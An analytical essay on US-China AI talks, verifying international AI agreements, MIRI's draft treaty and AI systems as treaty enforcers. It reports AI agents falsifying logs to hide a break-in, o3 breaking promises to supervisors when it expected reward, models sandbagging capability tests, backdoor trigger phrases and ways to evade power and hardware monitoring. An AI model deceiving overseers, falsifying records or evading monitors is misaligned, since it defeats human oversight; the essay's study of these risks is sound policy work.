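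### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not provide for inspections or limit what either country could build. It was also easy to agree to, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. After their Beijing summit in May, the White House announced that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). Beijing confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). But Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round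 two* (2026) that the leaders' talks on AI guardrails ended with nothing signed.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the next, more specific attempt on 20 September, when he proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out export controls on chips, the part of AI policy that most directly affects the balance of power.

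Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington days later. They set up a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not say whether Xi liked the term as much as Trump claimed.

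Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the U.S. and Chinese governments did not say which incidents their planned AI incident channel would cover or what they would have to tell each other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes one incident it might cover, in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack.

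The technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for warning each other. Each government would also have to take the other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

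Bessent hoped for more from the November meeting in Shenzhen. He said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he thought later talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and criminals. Both countries would gain from preventing these, regardless of which was ahead in AI.

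Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement.

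The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi called on both sides to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needed approval, an officer might comply by approving a list of 1,000 targets in one minute. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

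Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says that nobody explained what they would contain or when negotiations would start. The published accounts of Shenzhen mention neither shared testing methods nor a date for opening the incident channel. The two leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for strategic stability, according to the Chinese readout in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

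### What each leader wants

Trump has become more open to safety rules but not to sharing power. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead should not open its technology to others. He put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Public comparisons of models suggest a shorter lead. After Shenzhen he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he repeated his claim that whoever wins the AI race wins.

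Xi asks for human control of AI and closer coordination, and his government wants the United Nations to play a central role in AI governance. These positions suit the country that is behind, but they may still be sincere. The United States also found arms control more attractive once it could no longer stay far ahead of the Soviet Union.

The contest over chips continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rules took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. They require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thought September's modest results might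 already be close to the most the relationship could produce. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard for either side to accept limits.

On 19 November Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, in the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Their declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. The five permanent members of the Security Council endorsed it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration doesn't mention AI, as Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να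 διεξαχθεί»* (2026) notes.

Some Europeans feared a new Yalta. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format will not bring peace". Putin answered that Yalta had merely "codified the existing reality", and that today's conflicts would also have to end with acceptance of the facts on the ground. Ukrainians could reasonably take that as a threat. But the summit divided nothing, and Croucher says it did not even carve out spheres of influence.

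The American and Chinese agreements on AI set no limits on AI capabilities or compute, establish no spheres of influence and include no penalty for breaking a promise. Their closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can prevent an accidental war, and it may build habits that later agreements need. But the first limits on long-range missiles came nine years after that hotline, and governments may have much less time to agree on limits for AI.

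### Wider efforts and the December summit

Other governments tried to widen the talks in November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

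Two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call gives smaller states a place in the discussion, unlike the Shenzhen talks. But both leading AI powers would have to consent to any binding Security Council decision, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

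Britain has the most concrete plan for continuing the talks. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Like the other two initiatives, the compact as announced would let each country build AI as powerful as it liked and keep any resulting advantage.

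Before Britain takes over the G20, the United States will host its summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), and Russia is sending its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. They will have more urgent business than AI. The US-China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that Washington accuses Beijing of breaking its promise on rare earth supplies.

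## Could compliance with an AI agreement be checked?

A violation of an AI agreement would be much harder to detect than a halt in Chinese rare earth exports. American manufacturers notice when a shipment fails to arrive, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions.

A government checking on a rival has to establish that the rival uses its declared chips and AI systems as agreed, and that it has no undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this into four checks:

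- Declared work took place as described. A state that reported training a weather model might really have trained a cyberweapon.
- Declared work followed the rules. A state might honestly report a training run and hope nobody noticed that it lacked approval.
- Known data centres did no other large jobs on the side.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks. Suppose inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A sensible cheat would then build a hidden data centre, and the system as a whole would have only a 30 percent chance of catching it.

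Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Inspectors can examine the sites a state shows them, but to be sure there are no others, they would have to check every warehouse, tunnel and military base. Even an honest government could not prove that it has no hidden sites by opening more buildings, because inspectors could not be sure they had seen them all.

Closer inspection would make cheating harder, but it would also expose secrets. An inspector might steal the models, and no government wants foreigners examining its military and intelligence work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements. Inspectors also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon contains dangerous knowledge, and a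 developer who saw the questions beforehand could train the model to pass.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is a complete draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades.

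At first, only the United States and China would sit on an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. Other countries could join the agreement, and only countries that had joined could buy AI chips. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform:

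| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to improve a model that already exists | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for medical AI or self-driving cars.

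Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to register larger groups, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Until better monitoring devices existed, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips.

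The draft also bans research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on spreading training over many small sites. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

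A country that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and everyone would promise in advance not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger groups of chips.

Enforcement looks weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. It could also block a formal finding that it had cheated. A refusal would look very suspicious, and the other side could still act on its own intelligence. But the remedy would then be an attack on a nuclear power's data centres, which would carry the escalation risks that critics see in MAIM.

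The MIRI researchers admit that their agreement would have major drawbacks. The world would give up useful new AI, the United States would lose its lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments could also abuse their new powers to watch researchers, although MIRI thinks a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in dictatorship. The researchers also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

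AI progress since 2025 has made the draft harder to apply. The draft mainly controls the training of new models, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help build superintelligence. METR's finding that AI helped roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic makes that assumption doubtful. An agreement signed now would probably also have to control what existing models do, which the draft says would require more invasive checks.

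### Building the inspector into the hardware

A device attached to each AI chip could replace some of the human inspectors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this "guarantee processor", which can then sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train" without revealing the model or the exact number. If someone opens the case, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip.

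The same device could enforce rules as well as check them. A rule that several states must consent to a large training run might work like this:

1. The guarantee processors on all the chips in a job identify themselves to one another and add up the operations.
2. Before the total passes the agreed limit, they look for a licence carrying the digital signatures of the required states.
3. If a signature is missing or the licence has expired, the chips stop.

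If both Washington and Beijing had to sign, neither could secretly start a large run on these chips, but either could hold up harmless research to get its way in a trade dispute. The devices would stop working without regular software updates, perhaps every three months. Anyone who gained sole control of the updates could therefore shut down other countries' AI, which is close to the kind of power an agreement is supposed to prevent. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a quorum of states change the rules.

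Petrie and colleagues expect the main components to be possible "in the coming years". MIRI's draft relies on a more specific estimate for on-chip governance mechanisms in general, which is that developing ones that would withstand a capable state with a lot to lose if caught would take two to five years. MIRI thinks adding them to existing chips could take another one or two years. If serious work had begun when the draft appeared, the devices would be in place between late 2028 and late 2032.

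The hardest engineering problem is making a device that a government cannot secretly defeat when the chip is in its own building. Commercial security hardware has a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. They also estimate that replacing 4 million flawed H100s would cost about $120 billion. Devices separate from the chips would be easier to replace, but installing millions of them would still be a huge job.

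Even a perfect device would not solve every problem. Developers can train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and nobody has a reliable way to detect this while keeping the model secret. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that anyone could list every worrying capability beforehand.

### What works now and what might work later

Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them in 2025 and after five years of serious effort:

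| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' work |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources in a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These ratings are fairly cautious, because they assume that developers can train large models across many small sites and that AI will need much less computing power. But a few years of serious effort is a demanding condition, and governments have shown little sign of meeting it.

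Baker and colleagues found six largely independent ways to check compliance. The three closest to ready rely on people, through protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The other three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues outline plausible solutions to every problem they identified with the technical methods, but they think a determined state could evade these methods until researchers make much more progress.

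Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it on computers they trust. If a company had falsified 5 percent of the run, repeating 60 randomly chosen parts would give them a 95 percent chance of checking at least one false part. They would also compare the declared work with the electricity used, to see whether the chips had done anything else. But a cheat might invent results that pass when repeated, or hide a job small enough to fall within the margin of error of the electricity comparison.

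Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how a state could keep its secrets during such checks:

1. While a data centre works, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are digital fingerprints that identify data without revealing it.
2. The operator later takes the data to a neutral data centre guarded by both sides.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, then run the inspectors' tests.
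4. Only the result leaves the building.

The neutral data centre does not exist yet, but a simpler version has worked. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on their private data without showing the data to one another. They used confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it against the United States or China. If the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in late 2026 extended to the methods behind these fingerprints, a state that knew of the weaknesses might also be able to forge a fingerprint.

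Researchers are also working on ways to monitor data centres from outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would fingerprint and time-stamp all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. The design is schematic and does not address whether the declared work was allowed.

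Power use may also reveal hidden training. Chips in a training run mostly work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second in an example from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In the paper's model, chips that answer users' questions do not produce that rhythm. But the equipment that delivers power to the data centre can suppress a narrow band of frequencies. If the rhythm falls within that band, the signal disappears while everything else looks normal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the current flowing into the chips and cites recordings in which training was hidden among declared work for users. A government determined to cheat would be a much harder test than these technical studies.

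### Finding hidden chips

Large data centres are hard to hide, but smaller ones are much harder to find. The times and difficulty ratings below come from MIRI's draft, and the power figures assume 700 watts for each H100:

| H100s or equivalent | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
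| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Starting to get difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Difficult |

A large declared data centre could therefore break the limit in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break it in under two weeks, but would need more than three years for a training run 100 times as large. Such a cluster could hardly threaten rivals who were free to use hundreds of thousands of chips, but it might slowly overtake rivals observing a long halt, so strict agreements need better detection than loose ones.

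China may already have enough smuggled chips to build many hidden clusters. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. Even the lower number would fill 100 clusters of 1,000 chips each, although many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial use. Governments could trace some of them through sales records, repair shops and informers.

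The best reply to this objection is that secret projects need people, who might report them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each person in a project that size had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one did. A state could reduce the risk by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. It could also use AI to do more of the work, so that fewer people were needed. With only 30 people, the chance of a report would fall to 14 percent. AI progress is therefore making an agreement more urgent while weakening one of the few ways of checking it that are ready to use. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might report violations, but the systems' owners could train them not to.

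### Cheaper training and better algorithms

Chip limits become less effective as training becomes more efficient. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Someone could then train it in a week on 16 unmonitored H100s. The technical body could lower the limits, but the groups of chips it needed to monitor would soon be too small to find.

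This is why the draft restricts research. If the restrictions slowed the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the same fall would take about 11 years. But one good idea could shorten that by several years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

A ban on research is also much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can develop a new algorithm on ordinary computers. MIRI thinks large secret efforts would probably be noticed but concedes that small ones might not be. Making the research illegal would still slow it down, since most researchers want to keep their jobs and publish their work.

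Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a particular level of AI out of everyone's hands indefinitely. Their more modest aim is to use verification to give governments time to prepare defences before the newest capabilities spread. This seems more realistic, but time to prepare is of little use if the first country to get a new capability can immediately use it to dominate the others.

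### What the chips cannot show

Checks on data centres reveal little about how armies use AI. A small model may be enough to guide a drone, and it can run on a chip inside the drone, far from any inspector. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could go into weapons too, but nobody knows how to stop an army from replacing them when a war starts. Military data centres are easier to monitor in principle, but MIRI's draft would accept less intrusive checks there, which might make them the best place to hide forbidden work.

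Verification could still help keep civilian AI out of military hands. Guarantee processors could restrict a powerful model to approved chips in known civilian data centres, and Harack thinks a state might be able to show that those data centres were doing civilian work. China would then have less reason to fear that an American company's newest model was secretly designing weapons, though it would learn nothing about models the Pentagon had trained elsewhere.

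A register of chips would also directly measure one part of the balance of power. If rivals agreed to hold computing power in fixed proportions, much as the Washington Naval Treaty required for battleships, inspectors could count the chips and adjust for their speed. The count would not include robots, factories or drones, so a country could keep to its share of chips and still pull ahead by building more of those, as navies built more cruisers in the 1920s.

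## Could AI systems enforce a settlement between rivals?

Inspectors can report that a country has more chips than it promised, but they cannot make it give up the extra ones. People keep contracts partly because courts and police can punish anyone who breaks them, but no court or police force could punish the United States or China in that way. An AI system might be able to enforce an agreement between rivals if they gave it enough weapons to punish whichever of them broke it, and rules that none of them could change alone.

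### The argument for an AI enforcer

The argument for such a system has seven steps:

1. Rivals almost always have some deal that both would prefer to war, and both would save money if they could safely disarm. (Argued)
2. They arm and fight anyway mainly because nobody can enforce their promises or check their secrets without exposing them. (Argued)
3. An AI system in control of weapons could keep to a fixed set of rules indefinitely. (Assumed)
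4. The rivals' AI systems could work out the terms and verify one another well enough. (Argued, but as a guess)
5. Leaders would trust the result, because AI would by then be running much of their armies and economies. (Argued, but as a forecast)
6. Unless one side wins first, rivals would therefore hand over their weapons rather than fight. (Follows if the earlier steps hold)
7. Small agreements would grow into a permanent one, because everyone would rather end the threat of force for good than face new challengers. (Mostly assumed)

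The first two steps come from Fearon and Powell and are the most secure. They fail only if a government counts its rival's suffering as a gain in itself, because war's destruction would then not be a reason to avoid it.

States have sometimes created a common authority with the power to enforce rules on them. The American states accepted a federal government with its own army in the 1780s, and members of the European Union let a common court overrule their national laws. But the American states had just fought a war on the same side, and keeping them together later took a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

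The fifth step does not require complete trust. A leader who saw a 30 percent chance of losing everything to a rival might accept a 10 percent chance that the enforcer would fail. For now, though, governments are moving away from this kind of enforcer. Trump and Xi's reported agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations is hard to reconcile with an AI that has its own weapons. In *AI #197* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that many people in the AI debate reject handing the future to AI, and that many see strong forces pushing towards it.

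The last step has little historical support. Arms control between Washington and Moscow became more ambitious for about two decades after 1972, then mostly shrank until the last treaty expired. No one enforced those agreements, so the comparison is inexact. But a country that expects to be stronger next year has a reason to limit what it agrees to now.

### Building a system that neither side owns

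Rivals could jointly train the AI system that enforces their settlement. Each would help choose its rules and training data, watch the training and test the finished system. The main danger is a back door, such as a secret phrase that makes the system obey whoever planted it. Each side's engineers would have to be confident that they could find any back door the other side had hidden.

Rivals could also let their AI systems inspect each other's weights. This would expose valuable secrets, and reading the weights does not by itself reveal how a system will behave.

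Joint custody would make tampering harder. The two governments could encrypt the enforcer's weights and split the key. For example, one government could hold a random number and the other the difference between that number and the key. With suitable arithmetic, neither number alone would reveal anything about the key. But this protects the weights only in storage, and to run the system, someone has to load them onto chips in some country's territory.

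In settling custody, the two governments must also decide who can switch the enforcer off. If the system runs only while both supply their part of the key, either can escape punishment by withholding its part. If neither can stop the system, both have to live with its mistakes. A group of other countries could hold the switch, but that would give them great power over both rivals.

### AI that refuses to break a treaty

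Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose something less ambitious. Each state would keep its own AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents would obey their government except when an order would break a particular treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it, an agent would go through a routine like this:

1. It looks for treaty provisions that the plan might breach.
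2. It works out the plausible readings of those provisions, and consults an arbitration body's rulings if the text is unclear.
3. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach.
4. If that exceeds the legal risk the treaty allows, it refuses and looks for another plan.

The permitted risk of a breach would have to be very low for each decision. If agents may act whenever that risk is below 5 percent, and they take 1,000 decisions with a 4 percent risk each, they will commit about 40 breaches.

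Without such limits, AI agents could make treaties harder to keep. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about "henchmen", agents that break a treaty to help their government without being ordered to. Other countries could not tell this from a deliberate violation. AI agents might also lack the conscience and fear of prosecution that stop some human officials from breaking treaties. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated tasks to AI, and machines carried out requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

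Treaty-following agents would make inspections less intrusive, because inspectors would only have to confirm that all of an army's agents were of the approved kind, instead of watching everything the army did. This would still be hard to verify, because a government could run other agents from a different department or retrain the approved ones. Chip monitoring might help if it could show which models were running.

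These agents would refuse to take part in a breach but would not punish one. Refusal would matter more as armies automated. A government whose agents did 90 percent of its military work could hardly launch a surprise attack if they all refused, unless it had replacements ready.

The agents would also need to be good at legal reasoning. AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a leading international-law competition in 2025 earned average to superior scores, although judges found their legal analysis weak. In another set of experiments, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but had not used that method to reach their answers. Newer models probably reason better. The mismatch between the described method and the one used is the more worrying finding for a treaty, because a rival would want to rely on an agent's explanation of why it acted.

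### Commitments can also be threats

The ability to bind oneself is not always peaceful. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, sorts the ways in which AI systems might make binding commitments to one another:

| Approach | How it could work between rivals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Each AI reads how the other makes decisions | Today's neural networks are opaque, and an AI could set a trap elsewhere before the inspection |
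| Central arbitrator | A far more powerful AI, built jointly, judges whether promises are sincere | It is expensive and has to stay well ahead of everyone it judges |
| Network of trust | Two AIs that cannot read each other rely on a third that both can | The links may be missing where they matter |
| Automatic device | A simple machine responds to a sensor | It causes false alarms and cannot handle complicated terms |
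| Delegation | A negotiator has different goals from its owner | The owner has to prove that it cannot change those goals |
| Repeated dealings | A cheat loses future deals | It fails when one act could eliminate the other side |

Leskelä expects cooperative promises to be easier to make credible than most threats, because proving a sophisticated commitment takes the other side's help. A blackmail victim is unlikely to help with a long inspection to confirm that the threat is serious. Automatic devices are an exception, since they can make a threat of destruction credible without anyone's cooperation, but they cannot represent a detailed contract. Credible threats may therefore come well before credible agreements, since the Soviet Union had Dead Hand, its system for nuclear retaliation, decades ago, and nobody has yet built an AI that rivals would trust with a treaty.

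Commitments can also clash. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes two AI systems that can each lock in a demand before they negotiate. If one locks in a demand for 50 percent of a resource and the other for 70 percent, both demands cannot be met, and each system does what it had planned to do if talks failed, which may be to fight.

Suppose the American and Chinese systems are dividing 100 units of computing power. Each can stay flexible or lock in a demand for 70. The payoffs, with the American one first, are:

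| | China stays flexible | China locks in 70 |
|---|---|---|
| United States stays flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| United States locks in 70 | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

If the American system estimates a 60 percent chance that China will stay flexible, locking in is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46 and staying flexible is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42, so it locks in. A Chinese system that makes the same calculation also locks in, and each side ends with 10.

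If one system learns of the other's commitment in time, it does better to accept 30 than to fight. Each therefore has a reason to commit first and to avoid learning what the other has committed to. In DiGiovanni's model, an AI might close the channel through which it learns of its rival's commitments, to show that those commitments cannot influence it, and the rival might do the same.

This example is troubling because DiGiovanni assumes perfect credibility and no private information. Solving the commitment problem would therefore not guarantee peace, because rivals could use the same tools to bind themselves to incompatible demands.

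AI systems could reduce this danger with conditional commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a 2024 result that AIs sufficiently transparent to one another each have an incentive to avoid catastrophic failures. If they all adopt the right strategies, each does at least as well as it would in the peaceful trade it likes least, though that could still be a very bad deal.

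A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested making the penalty for a clash proportional. Suppose each side wants 51 percent of a resource and destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, so the clash wastes 6 percent of the resource instead of starting a war. Both remedies work only if the rivals can read each other's commitments.

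### Can developers build an AI that keeps its word?

Developers shape advanced models partly through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers intend or to score well with the grader. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who preferred honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

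A late training version of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. More training made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought would earn a reward.

These versions had no safety training, so the results do not show how OpenAI's finished products behave, and the upward trend appeared on only some tasks. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may behave worst when oversight is absent or has lost its leverage. An AI enforcer would be in that position, because the two governments would grade it during testing but neither could retrain it once it held the weapons.

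Looking inside the model would be a better test, but the methods are immature. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully understand neural networks to safety work that can produce useful results in 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Part of the reason is urgency. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.2 model was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

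Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could work less well as AI develops.

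Behavioural tests still have some value. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test results also tended to behave better in use. But OpenAI concedes that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter.

An AI enforcer would have to be far more reliable than a workplace assistant. To be 95 percent confident that it would fail in fewer than one crisis in 1,000, testers would need to run it through about 3,000 realistic simulated crises without a single failure. The system would also have to be unable to tell the simulations from real crises.

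Outsiders are only beginning to get the access such tests would require. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four independent assessors, who can examine some of its unfinished models, source code and training data. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports. Mowshowitz thinks this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. If Chinese officials were asked to entrust their country's survival to a jointly built AI, they would surely want more access than American companies now give to friendly organisations.

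The third step is therefore the weakest. Nobody can yet show a hostile government that an AI will keep to its rules once no one can correct it. More capable AI might be able to check this better than people can, but the governments would then need a reason to trust that AI too.

### If one side wins before the enforcer is ready

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example of how much rivals could gain by agreeing early. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources, and the loser keeps 1. Suppose also that each values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. The gamble is then worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give each 5,000.

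Both rivals would accept an even split until one side's chance of winning passed about 92 percent. The best time to sign is therefore early, but that is also when the technology for enforcing the deal is least tested.

If one actor came close to a decisive advantage, fear might push the others to negotiate with it, or threaten it, while they still could. This could save a settlement, but the same fear could lead them to attack. The central uncertainty in the argument is probably whether AI helps rivals cooperate faster than it helps one of them win.

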